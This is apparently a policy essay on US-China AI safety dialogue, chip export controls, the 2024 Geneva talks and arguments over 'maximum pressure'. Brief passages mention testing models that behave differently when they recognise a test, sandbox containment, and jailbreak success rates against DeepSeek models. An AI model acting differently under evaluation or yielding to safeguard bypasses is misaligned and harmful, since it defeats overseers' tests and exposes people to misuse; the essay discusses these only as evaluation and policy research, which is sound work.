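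CAISI's domestic position is also insecure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the centre's new head after four days because of earlier work for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to temporarily stop publishing evaluations.

Universities and independent evaluators such as METR avoid most of these problems, but they cannot commit a government to anything. This is part of what the Asia Society calls the "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who know how to test frontier models usually lack the power to act on the results, while the agencies with that power lack the knowledge. CAISI cannot block a release, and its agreements with American laboratories are voluntary. Separation tends to widen the gap, because the organisations furthest from containment are the easiest for Chinese researchers to trust but have the least influence over policy. Bessent, by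 contrast, has the president's backing but is deeply involved in the economic contest.

Matching counterparts are no easier to find on the Chinese side. The foreign ministry represents China abroad but lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct the agencies that regulate AI. The commerce ministry has more power, though higher-ranking bodies can overrule it in sensitive cases. China's nearest equivalent to CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing institutions. It does not test models, although several of its members do. One of those members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the Entity List, so a restriction directly affects an organisation that separation is supposed to protect and would make its participation in official talks awkward.

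Accounts of the 2024 Geneva talks differ on what was mismatched. MacCarthy and Schonander, like the Carnegie Endowment, blame the pairing of American technical experts with Chinese political officials. The Asia Society says that general diplomatic and security staff ran the talks, and that both governments lacked institutions with technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them. On its account, better-matched delegations would not have been enough, because nobody at the table could have carried out an agreement. The channel did not continue after the American administration changed.

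The Asia Society concludes that when leaders endorse talks without building institutions to support them, they produce "a channel, not a process". The agreed system for reporting AI incidents may have the same weakness. As of mid-November 2026, public statements included no details on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

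This finding weakens the case for separation, which can protect talks without ensuring that they produce results. It also weakens the case against the controls, because both bureaucracies would remain fragmented even if Washington lifted every restriction. Critics therefore cannot blame the controls for every promise that the two governments fail to carry out.

### Topics that rivals can discuss at low risk

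Some safety research would help China build stronger AI. RAND points out that a test of whether a model can assist with cyberattacks could also help a developer train a model to do so. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, can teach it Chinese Communist Party ideology as easily as American values. RAND therefore prefers less technical topics, such as risk management, incident reporting and "red lines" for dangerous behaviour. It thinks Americans could learn from China about incident reporting, which all three Chinese AI regulations in force in January 2025 required in some form.

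RAND partly agrees with the objection that China's skilled researchers will discover most technical methods for themselves, but argues that a lead of even a few months could be valuable if AI progress speeds up. However, its advice to avoid technical matters would also exclude many of the methods that could make Chinese models safer.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compare four areas by whether cooperation would advance the most capable AI systems overall, help the rival catch up, reveal other national secrets, or give a hostile partner an opportunity to cause harm. They judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on methods of verifying claims about AI and on shared protocols, such as safety frameworks and definitions of an AI incident, than on shared infrastructure and model evaluations. They base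 these judgements on reasoning rather than measurements, and they do not compare the benefits of the four areas, so a low-risk area may not be a useful one.

Protocols are relatively safe because they mostly record what both sides already know. Evaluations can reveal more, because testers need to draw out a model's best performance to find out whether it is dangerous, and the techniques for doing this can also improve the model in ordinary use. Telling language models to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved their results on many tasks. A precise test for a dangerous ability also helps a developer who wants that ability measure progress toward it.

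Verifying the use of computing power shows how the four criteria work in practice. Suppose a company says it trained a model on 10,000 chips for thirty days, and a foreign government wants to check. The government only needs to confirm or reject that claim and does not need to know how the model works or what it can do, so a method for checking the claim would probably do little to advance AI.

The method also wouldn't give either side much advantage if both agreed beforehand on what it could reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare such an agreement to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allow foreign observation flights over their territory but limit the resolution of the sensors.

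The risk to other secrets is greater. Inspectors in a data centre might see its security systems, and engineers designing a monitoring device might need detailed knowledge of the chips. Some proposed devices would reduce the need for that knowledge by working independently of a chip's design. A dishonest partner could also hide a flaw in the monitoring system and use it later to fake compliance. To make this harder, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the system in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Someone could still tamper with the equipment, so governments might also need spot checks on shipments of chips. These methods are at an early stage, but rivals could work on them together before relying on them in a treaty.

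This topic is fairly safe for the United States to share, but it may be hard to separate from containment because it concerns the resource that export controls restrict. A device that could show how much computing power a Chinese company had used might also help BIS enforce its rule on rented chips, which would give Chinese experts reason to worry. A shared definition of an AI incident would be less contentious. The two governments would have to decide which events are serious enough to report, what to include in the reports and who should receive them, but they could do this without examining each other's chips or models.

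Supporters of engagement are most interested in one of the harder areas, testing for dangerous new abilities. Sheehan thinks that sharing ways to do this could be among the most valuable results of the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander call testing methods "a key exchange". Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods with China falls in the same area.

Sheehan proposes to judge each method by weighing its effect on safety against its effect on capability. If it would make a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it. The principle is sensible, but nobody can measure safety and capability on a common scale, so officials who disagree about China would probably disagree about the numbers too. If a method seems too risky to share, Sheehan would discuss general approaches to testing instead.

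Some kinds of testing fit the rule better than others. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that, at a Brookings event in October, Sheehan suggested working on how to evaluate the risk of losing control of a model, how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build closed "sandboxes" that can contain them. Better containment does not obviously make a model more capable, and Bucknall and colleagues also see less risk in evaluating systems that supervise AI than in evaluating the AI itself. RAND's concern that better "brakes" would encourage China to use AI more boldly still applies, particularly to military use.

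The Asia Society suggests that the most practical early topic may be the danger of AI helping people make weapons of mass destruction, since neither government wants outsiders to gain that ability. But the American agency that tests models for nuclear risks does so in a Top Secret environment. The two governments could still tell each other that they run such tests, and perhaps what they do when a model fails, while keeping the test questions secret.

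### Whether Beijing accepts the division

China's recent conduct offers some support for the view that restriction and engagement can be kept separate. According to Stanciuc, Beijing has wanted to reopen chip controls more consistently than any other subject. Yet Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that China agreed to a regular AI dialogue and an incident channel days after talks that excluded chip controls. Beijing gave up little by agreeing, though, because the arrangement did not limit Chinese AI and the same officials could still complain about chips in their trade talks.

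Chinese statements also treat restriction and engagement as parts of one relationship. The commerce ministry's October protest mentioned the AI dialogue alongside the two presidents' "consensus", according to Xinhua. In November the ministry said the rule on rented computing power departed from that consensus, Global Times reports. The ministry did not threaten to leave the dialogue, but its wording would make leaving easy to justify later.

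Working through independent American organisations can make contact easier for the Chinese government to approve, but its approval is still needed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the October event that a "green light from the top in China" matters even if the official dialogue is limited at first. METR may have no connection with export controls, but its potential Chinese partners still have to consider what their own government will tolerate.

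Chinese observers do not see a clear division between institutions on the American side either. The Asia Society says that close cooperation between Washington and the leading laboratories strengthens Beijing's belief that those companies are becoming part of the national security state. Some Chinese researchers also argue that they cannot properly assess a model's dangers without access to it, but people in Washington may hear this as a demand for American technology. Leaving model access off the agenda, as MacCarthy and Schonander recommend, would avoid this dispute but would also mean adopting the American view of which issues belong to safety and which to competition.

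Supporters of separation do not all agree on that boundary. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants tighter export controls and narrow safety talks that do not cover them. MacCarthy and Schonander welcome his support for separate talks but reject his aim of reaching safety agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain American AI. His plan would require Beijing to leave chip controls out of talks that could still limit Chinese AI.

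## The case that restrictions make a safety agreement more likely

McGuire does not expect Beijing to accept those terms yet. He wants Washington to worsen China's prospects in the AI race until an agreement looks better to Beijing than competing. He led US-China AI policy on the National Security Council under President Biden, and was earlier the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. He is defending a policy he worked on, but he also knows more than most commentators about negotiating with a rival.

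### "Maximum pressure"

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, McGuire accepts that the United States and China share some interests, since both would suffer if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon. But he argues that Chinese leaders worry more about falling behind the United States than about terrorists, and that they see safety talks as a way to get the technology they need to catch up. As long as they think they can catch up, they will refuse any limit that would stop them. If they did agree to one, he says, nobody could verify compliance, and Beijing would probably break it because it would not fear punishment.

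McGuire sees one way to change this as loosening the controls, letting China catch up, and hoping that Beijing keeps its promises and does not use its new capabilities against the United States. He rejects this as a gamble on China's goodwill.

Washington could instead keep its present policy and wait for a crisis. In McGuire's account, American and Soviet negotiators made no substantive progress on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Within nine months, the two countries had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Chinese leaders have never been through such a crisis. McGuire rejects this option too, because it depends on a disaster bad enough to change Chinese leaders' minds.

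McGuire prefers "maximum pressure". Washington would cut off the American computing power that China still gets through legal purchases, rental, smuggling, and chipmaking with American technology. He estimates that this could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. The two governments could hold talks confined to safety at the same time. He argues that once Beijing saw a wide and growing gap and regarded American AI as a profound threat, it would accept limits on its own AI in return for even modest limits on America's. It would also be more likely to comply, because it would expect the United States to use its superior models to detect cheating and retaliate.

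McGuire gives little support for that last step. He does not explain how a better model would reveal a secret training run, even though he has just said that an agreement would be impossible to verify. He also does not show how he arrived at 18 or 24 months. As evidence of China's dependence, he says that it will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. That figure leaves out the chips that Chinese companies have bought, rented or smuggled, so it indicates how much tighter controls could hurt them, not how far behind they are now.

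### The size of the American lead

McGuire's figure of eight months matches an estimate that CAISI (2026) published in May after testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI used a method from school exams, with models as the students and tasks as the questions. It gives each model an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty score, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is one half when the scores are equal and higher when ability exceeds difficulty. CAISI then looked for when American models had reached the same ability, and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old.

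DeepSeek put its own lag at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tests. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public, which developers cannot easily prepare for.

Later estimates show no clear trend. In July, Import AI (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had found leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber abilities, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives a similar estimate from Mozilla. But in late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

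China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) describes a performance gap of about 3 per cent, the smallest on record. Percentages can make a lead look smaller than it is, because strong and weaker models both score close to full marks on easier tests. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on one mathematics test, against 100 per cent for the best American model, but on an unpublished software test it scored 44 per cent, against 78.

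After four years of controls, most estimates put the American lead at well under a year. McGuire blames loopholes, which he thinks Washington could close. His critics doubt that chip controls can produce a much larger lead.

### When both sides would accept limits

A simple example with invented numbers shows how a larger lead could help produce an agreement or prevent one. Suppose that winning an unrestricted AI race is worth 100 to either state, losing is worth nothing, and the race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. A treaty limiting both states would prevent the disaster and preserve some of the leader's advantage, so it is worth 60 to the leader and 40 to the follower. Each state signs only if the treaty is worth more to it than racing. Racing is worth 90 multiplied by the state's chance of winning if no disaster happens.

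| Gap | Follower's chance of winning | Value of racing to follower | Value of racing to leader | Response to the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45 | 45 | Follower refuses |
| Moderate | 40% | 36 | 54 | Both sign |
| Large | 10% | 9 | 81 | Leader refuses |

McGuire's argument applies to the move from no gap to a moderate one, when the follower gives up hope of a good result from racing and signs. But if the gap keeps growing, the leader loses interest, because it would be giving up a likely victory worth 81 for a treaty worth 60. McGuire does not say why a United States with a two-year lead would accept even modest limits.

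The leader could offer a more one-sided treaty. Terms worth 85 to the leader and 15 to the follower would still be better for both than racing with a large gap. A bigger lead therefore doesn't rule out an agreement, but it makes the terms more like those Chen warned about in Global Times, in which a global brake locks in the latecomer's inferiority.

Whether any agreement is possible depends more on the risk of disaster than on the gap. If the risk were 30 per cent, racing with no gap would be worth only 35 to each state, and both would sign the original treaty. If it were zero, no treaty could make both better off, because whatever one gained, the other would lose. Pressure can change how the two states divide the benefits of an agreement, but those benefits exist only if both believe racing is dangerous. Scientific exchange could strengthen that belief, and containment may make such exchange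 harder.

The example also assumes both sides agree on the odds. If Chinese officials believe Chinese press reports of a 3 per cent gap, or expect Chinese chipmakers to catch up, they have reason to wait.

### Whether pressure brought Beijing to the table

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said during the May summit that Washington could have "wholesome discussions" with China about AI "because we are in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Mark Beall, a former Pentagon director of AI strategy, makes a similar claim in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), writing that the Geneva talks of 2024 produced nothing "because there was no leverage". He reports that the Chinese Communist Party advisers, laboratory directors and security strategists he had recently met complained about export controls, limits on remote computing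 and Entity List designations, always in that order, and then asked to move the conversation from competition to managing risk.

The timing does not fit this explanation well. Washington had been restricting chips for 19 months before the Geneva talks, and it loosened its policy on one important chip in January 2026, four months before the two presidents agreed to new talks. Other things had also changed. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) points out that China had begun investing more in AI safety, and that Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, had developed its own tests for extreme risks. Beall himself says that Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find unknown flaws in every major operating system, made the stakes real.

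Beijing's agreement to talk is also weak evidence that pressure works, since McGuire says it has long wanted a dialogue. Its acceptance of limits would be better evidence. McGuire expected the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to remain "a class of one", because neither country would give up the advantages of AI in any other military field. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the two leaders agreed in November 2026 that humans should be involved in all military decisions that use AI. They did so days after the new rule on rented computing power, so new restrictions evidently did not prevent the agreement. However, it is a broad principle that neither side can easily check, and it does not slow AI development in either country.

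### Why adversaries concede little

Research on economic sanctions gives a reason to expect less from pressure than McGuire does. In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that a government under sanctions considers future disputes as well as its present losses. In his account, a government that yields to an adversary loses what it concedes and also gives the adversary material advantages and a reputation for toughness to use in the next dispute. A government that yields to an ally worries less about this because it expects fewer serious conflicts with that ally.

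Drezner opens with two cases. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, United Nations sanctions cost it about half its pre-war national product, yet it surrendered no Kuwaiti territory until the American-led coalition used force. In 1991 the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel to stop new settlements in the occupied territories. The cost to Israel was far smaller, but the new government elected in 1992 agreed to freeze new settlements.

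Drezner's theory predicts that adversaries will make moderate concessions if sanctions hurt them much more than the country imposing them, and minor concessions if the difference is small. Tighter controls could in principle move China from minor to moderate concessions, but even these would be smaller than the significant concessions Drezner expects from allies.

McGuire's own evidence suggests that Chinese strategists think much as Drezner would expect. He reports that leading military thinkers describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they believe concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. In Beijing, Beall mentioned American-Soviet nuclear coordination, and a Chinese counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union". McGuire sees this attitude as a reason for more pressure. But a government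 that believes concessions hurt the Soviet Union may resist harder as its own position weakens.

The comparison with sanctions has limits. Drezner defines economic coercion as disrupting trade, or threatening to, unless the target meets a stated demand. Washington attached no safety demand to the chip controls, and McGuire wants to keep them out of the safety talks, so Beijing cannot end them by improving its safety practices. The controls are closer to an attempt to deny China a capability. Mutual limits would also bind the United States, which should make them easier for Beijing to accept than a one-sided concession. That advantage shrinks if a large American lead makes the terms one-sided.

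Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argues that most successful coercion should end at the threat stage, because a government that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has reason to concede before they start. Governments that let sanctions begin are more likely to have decided to endure them, and China has endured chip controls since 2022. This suggests that if Washington wants a particular safety measure, it would do better to threaten a new restriction and say exactly what would avert it than to impose the restriction first.

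### Whether chips provide enough leverage

The controls hurt Chinese AI companies, as complaints from Chinese founders suggest. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* suggests that, without the controls, China might have been the first country to build a cluster of a million AI chips.

Chatham House doubts that this advantage will last. Traders reportedly smuggle chips through grey markets in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and growing demand makes smuggling more profitable. Developers have also learned to build capable models with fewer resources. DeepSeek, for example, used memory more efficiently and trained on synthetic data generated by other AI models. As businesses adopt smaller models for particular tasks, a country can gain a good deal from AI without having the most powerful model.

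Smuggling is the strongest objection to McGuire's plan, which assumes that Washington can close the gaps in its controls. Chinese efficiency gains are a weaker objection, because American developers can adopt the same methods and run them on more chips. The gains may therefore make a given level of capability cheaper to reach without closing China's gap with the United States. Chatham House also criticises Washington's changes of direction. The Trump administration scrapped a sweeping Biden-era chip rule in May 2025 and later relaxed other controls, while Congress pushed to tighten them. Beijing has less reason to accept a lasting limit if it expects the next administration to reopen sales.

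After meeting Xi in 2025, Trump said he would reopen sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI models, to approved Chinese customers. Washington eased its licensing policy in January 2026 and approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). But in July, Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) described deliveries as negligible. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders".

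But Chinese companies had not lost interest. *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by late October a seller in mainland China was quoting roughly three times the previous year's price for an eight-chip H200 server. This was only an asking price, but it suggests scarcity. About 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that companies had to keep most of their American-licensed chips, up to 100,000 each, outside the mainland.

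The weak demand was therefore largely a result of Chinese policy. Beijing chose to leave its companies short of computing power so that they would depend less on American technology. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that the controls strengthened this wish for self-reliance. Beijing will not make large safety concessions to get chips that it turns down when it is free to buy them. It might concede more for better chips than the H200, which is no longer Nvidia's best, but it would still worry that Washington could cut off the supply.

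This weakens the idea of trading chips more than it weakens McGuire's plan, which is to use the controls to widen the gap. If Beijing refuses American chips before Chinese factories can replace them, its refusal may also widen the gap.

### Trading chips for safety

Singer defines a "chips for safety" deal as one in which Washington eases controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese commitments to stronger safety measures. Chinese diplomats sought relief from the controls in 2024, but few US experts on AI policy support such a trade. Some advocates of an international pause do want to ease the controls. *alesziegler's quick takes*, an EA Forum post, argues that if superintelligence is close, competition between the two countries is probably the main obstacle to a pause, and that lifting chip controls would help remove it. The aim is to build trust before an agreement, without requiring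 a safety measure in return.

Defenders of the controls answer that states give up weapons as part of an arms control treaty, not beforehand. This is a good reason not to ease the controls for nothing. But it also implies that Washington should be willing to relax them as part of a final agreement, which is a version of trading chips for safety. McGuire avoids this difficulty because he would offer Beijing limits on American AI instead of chips.

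Opponents of the trade have different reasons. McGuire fears what China would do with the chips. Sheehan thinks a government that works on safety only to obtain chips will do it badly. Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, do not discuss the trade by name, but they want narrow talks on global risks, "divorced from the ups and downs" of the wider relationship. They argue that such talks serve the selfish interests of both countries, so neither should need to be offered chips or anything else to attend. A chip deal would tie safety work to one of the most disputed subjects in that relationship, and the work could end if the deal collapsed.

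If Washington gave Beijing chips in exchange for safety commitments, Beijing could quietly neglect those commitments, and Washington could not easily take the chips back. Washington could reduce this risk by delivering the chips in stages, or by renting out computing power that it could switch off.

Sheehan's objection is most persuasive for safety research and testing, whose quality depends on people wanting to find problems. It applies less to a simple limit, such as a cap on the computing power a developer may use for one training run. A cap can work even with a reluctant government if the other side can verify compliance. Trading chips for a verifiable cap might therefore make sense even if trading them for better safety research would not, but the verification methods are still at an early stage.

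### Whether a weaker rival is worth the diplomatic cost

Supporters can defend containment even if it never leads to an agreement. McGuire argues that as the AI gap narrows, China becomes more able to threaten the United States through cyberattacks and military and intelligence operations, and Chinese companies take more of the economic gains. In November, Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. McGuire also thinks the United States loses little by pursuing containment, because Beijing would not have made a serious agreement anyway.

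This defence is most convincing for deliberate attacks by the Chinese state, because relative strength matters a great deal when one country's hackers face another's defenders. Singer notes that the latest American models have found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. With an eight-month lead, American companies could use such models to repair their software before Chinese models can find the same flaws, but the lead protects them only if they make the repairs in time.

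This argument is less convincing for accidents and crime. A criminal needs only a model that is good enough, not the world's best. In *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that Moonshot's model never gained the ability to run its own code on a target in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. But Moonshot's model once completed the simulated network attack mentioned earlier, though the network had no active defenders.

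Safeguards also affect how dangerous a model is. Knight and Singer cite US government research in which standard methods of bypassing safeguards produced harmful responses from DeepSeek's models 94 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for comparable American ones. Chip controls don't improve those safeguards, but exchanging safety methods might. If containment prevents that exchange, it could leave China with models that are less capable but easier to misuse.

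Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, point to a more serious danger. They accept that the controls have slowed China but think this only delays when it will have very powerful AI. Meanwhile, if Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, they might cut corners on safety, bring forward plans to invade Taiwan, or unite the industry behind a single national champion. Brundage and Werner did not think Beijing saw American AI this way in April 2025. But McGuire's plan depends on Beijing coming to see American AI as a profound risk to its security. He expects that fear to produce a treaty but does not explain why it would not produce the reactions Brundage and Werner describe.

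How much a delay is worth also depends on how soon AI becomes far more powerful. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that strict controls make less sense if superintelligence is distant, because they cut American suppliers off from the world's largest chip market. Its premise that progress had plateaued is out of date, since the Council on Foreign Relations describes large gains in the American models announced in April 2026. Rapid progress makes a lead of a few months more valuable, but it also makes a joint limit more urgent, so it does not settle the matter in favour of containment.

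Chip controls directly limit computing power, so they contain Chinese AI more than other restrictions do for the same diplomatic damage. Putting a research institute on the Entity List may do much less to slow Chinese AI. Washington could make it easier for listed institutes to take part in safety research while keeping its ban on the most advanced chips, without giving up much of the lead that McGuire wants to protect.

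## Official talks and chip controls from 2022 to 2025

Washington repeatedly tightened its chip controls in the same years that it began official talks on AI with Beijing, so the record of those talks can test some of these arguments. If talks continue after a new restriction, restrictions do not always end talks. The claim that talks would have achieved more without the restrictions is harder to test, because nobody can observe how 2024 would have gone if Washington had sold China its best chips.

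The two governments held no official AI dialogue until 19 months after the first controls, so talks under the controls cannot be compared with earlier ones. Controls and talks may also have grown together because of a common cause, without either encouraging the other. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 convinced many officials that AI mattered more than they had thought, which gave them reasons both to compete harder and to talk. *MAD problem* (2026), an article in The Economist, reports that China began pushing for international cooperation on AI soon after the release.

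| Date | Restriction or dispute | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | Beijing cancels or suspends eight kinds of contact, including climate talks |
| 7 October 2022 | US restricts advanced chips and chipmaking tools | No official AI dialogue exists yet |
| 14 November 2022 | | Biden and Xi meet in Bali and revive climate talks |
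| 17 October 2023 | US tightens the chip controls | |
| 1–2 November 2023 | | Both countries sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in Britain |
| 15 November 2023 | | Biden and Xi agree to AI talks at Woodside, California |
| 21 March 2024 | | UN General Assembly adopts an American resolution on AI; China co-sponsors it |
| 14 May 2024 | US announces steep tariff increases on Chinese goods | First official AI dialogue, in Geneva |
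| 1 July 2024 | | General Assembly adopts a Chinese resolution on AI; the US co-sponsors it |
| 17 July 2024 | Beijing protests against US arms sales to Taiwan | Beijing suspends arms control talks |
| 16 November 2024 | | Biden and Xi affirm human control of nuclear weapons |
| 2 December 2024 | US tightens the chip controls again | |
| 10–11 February 2025 | | China signs the Paris AI summit's statement; the US declines |
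| October 2025 | China tightens export controls on rare earths | Trump and Xi agree in Busan to work together on AI |

Beijing did not announce an end to AI talks after any of the three rounds of chip controls, but two of the rounds are weak tests of whether controls disrupt talks. In October 2022 there were no AI talks to end, and Beijing had already closed several other channels over Taiwan. By December 2024 the Biden administration had only seven weeks left in office. The October 2023 controls are the best test because they came while the two governments were preparing for a meeting between Xi and Biden, which Beijing could have called off.

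The timing of those controls also seems to have had little to do with diplomacy. According to the WIRED story *Inside the Biden Administration’s Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, Nvidia had designed a chip for the Chinese market that came right up to the limits of the 2022 rules, and officials wanted to close the gap. Four weeks later Xi agreed to start AI talks and to restore the military contacts that Beijing had cut off over Taiwan.

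One good test, or even three, cannot rule out a sizeable effect. Suppose each round of controls had a one in three chance of making Beijing break off AI talks. The chance of no break after three rounds would be (2/3)³, or about 30 per cent. If only the 2023 round counts as a good test, the chance would be 67 per cent. It would fall below 5 per cent only after eight rounds.

Washington also chooses when to issue its rules. If officials avoid publishing them just before an important meeting, the talks survive partly because they have not been under much strain. The December 2024 controls came 16 days after Biden's last meeting as president with Xi.

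China also joined multilateral agreements despite the controls, though those agreements required less of China. It signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after the October 2023 controls, alongside the United States, the European Union and 25 other countries, according to The Diplomat. The two UN resolutions of 2024 are not binding, but China co-sponsored the American one, which a government determined to reject any American initiative on AI would have refused to do.

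### The Geneva meeting

Biden and Xi made AI talks one of the three main goals they set at Woodside, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*, which also reported that nobody expected specific results from the first meeting. A US official told reporters beforehand that the two countries were competing to shape the rules for AI. Washington still hoped to find out whether some rules could be "embraced by all countries", according to CNBC Africa's *UPDATE 1-US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

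The officials met in a Geneva hotel for seven hours, with about nine people on each side, The Japan Times (2024) reports. Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the Americans. Commerce Department officials also attended, according to the White House (2024).

Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. The ministry's account, which Geopolitechs translated, lists officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

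Each side brought a grievance to the talks. The Americans said AI systems must be safe, secure and trustworthy, and raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". According to the South China Morning Post (2024), a US official had told reporters that Beijing was using AI in civilian, military and security work in ways that undermined the security of the United States and its allies. Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024) reports that Washington was also pressing China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons.

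China called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and stated its "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression", according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). Both governments described the discussion as constructive in separate statements.

Later American accounts are more critical. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a Los Angeles Times report, four people who attended say that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese officials treated the danger of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The Economist's sources go further, saying that the Chinese refused to discuss AI safety unless Washington lifted the controls on advanced chips.

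No second meeting followed under Biden. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, accepts in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the Geneva meeting produced no significant results, but says the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. He was responsible for both the controls and the talks, so he has an interest in showing that they were compatible.

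### Why Geneva disappointed

The official lists suggest that the two delegations differed less than the usual alternative to the linkage explanation assumes. According to that alternative, Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats. But four of the six Chinese bodies dealt with technology, industry or the internet, and one of them regulated generative AI. On the US side, Chhabra was a national security official who had helped plan the 2022 chip controls, according to *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*.

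The lists do not show who spoke or how much they knew about AI, so the Americans may be right that they had few technical counterparts. But the Chinese delegation faced a planner of the chip controls and officials from the Commerce Department, which enforced them. Even a Chinese delegation made up entirely of engineers might have had instructions to complain about the controls. If Beijing sent diplomats because it wanted to talk about chips, then linkage caused the mismatch, and the two are not competing explanations.

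Poor preparation made things worse. Ryan Hass, who directs the Brookings Institution's China centre, calls the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He says the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the likely results. Commentators still disagree about its subject. MacCarthy and Schonander say the meeting focused on military uses of AI, while Singer says the Americans came to discuss the most extreme risks.

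The day before the meeting, China's foreign ministry announced that the two sides had agreed to discuss technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). A diplomat would expect the last phrase to cover chips, so the announcement gave some warning that Beijing would raise them. The agreed agenda did not exclude export controls, even if the Americans had wanted it to.

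The Economist's claim that the Chinese refused to discuss safety is hard to reconcile with other accounts of the meeting. Both governments reported an exchange of views on AI risks, and a flat refusal seems unlikely in a meeting that lasted seven hours. Official summaries tend to make meetings sound better than they were, but the four attendees don't describe a refusal either. They say the Chinese heard the American concerns, dismissed them and moved on to chips.

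Chinese officials may have dismissed those concerns because they did not share them. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that they regarded losing control of AI as "a bit abstract", since China was concentrating on practical uses of AI in its economy. Officials who think a danger is theoretical have little to say about it and will raise what worries them instead. Selling China more chips would not have changed their view of that risk.

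Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and went to Geneva, doubts that the lack of interest was genuine. He says that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and that China's lag behind the United States is not a strategic choice. A government that wants concessions might play down a danger to make its cooperation seem more valuable. The public record doesn't show whether the disbelief was real or a bargaining tactic, and members of the delegation may have had different views.

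Sullivan also says that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The controls must have strengthened that suspicion, although he describes it as a general attitude to American diplomacy. The Geneva meeting gives critics of the controls some support, because export controls took up time and gave the Chinese side a reason to distrust American talk of limits. But the meeting was badly prepared and the two delegations disagreed about how dangerous AI was, so it might have disappointed even without chip controls.

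### The nuclear statement

On 16 November 2024, six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Washington made no public concession on chips in return, and it tightened the controls soon afterwards. Beijing therefore appears to have been willing to reach at least some agreements on AI without relief from the controls.

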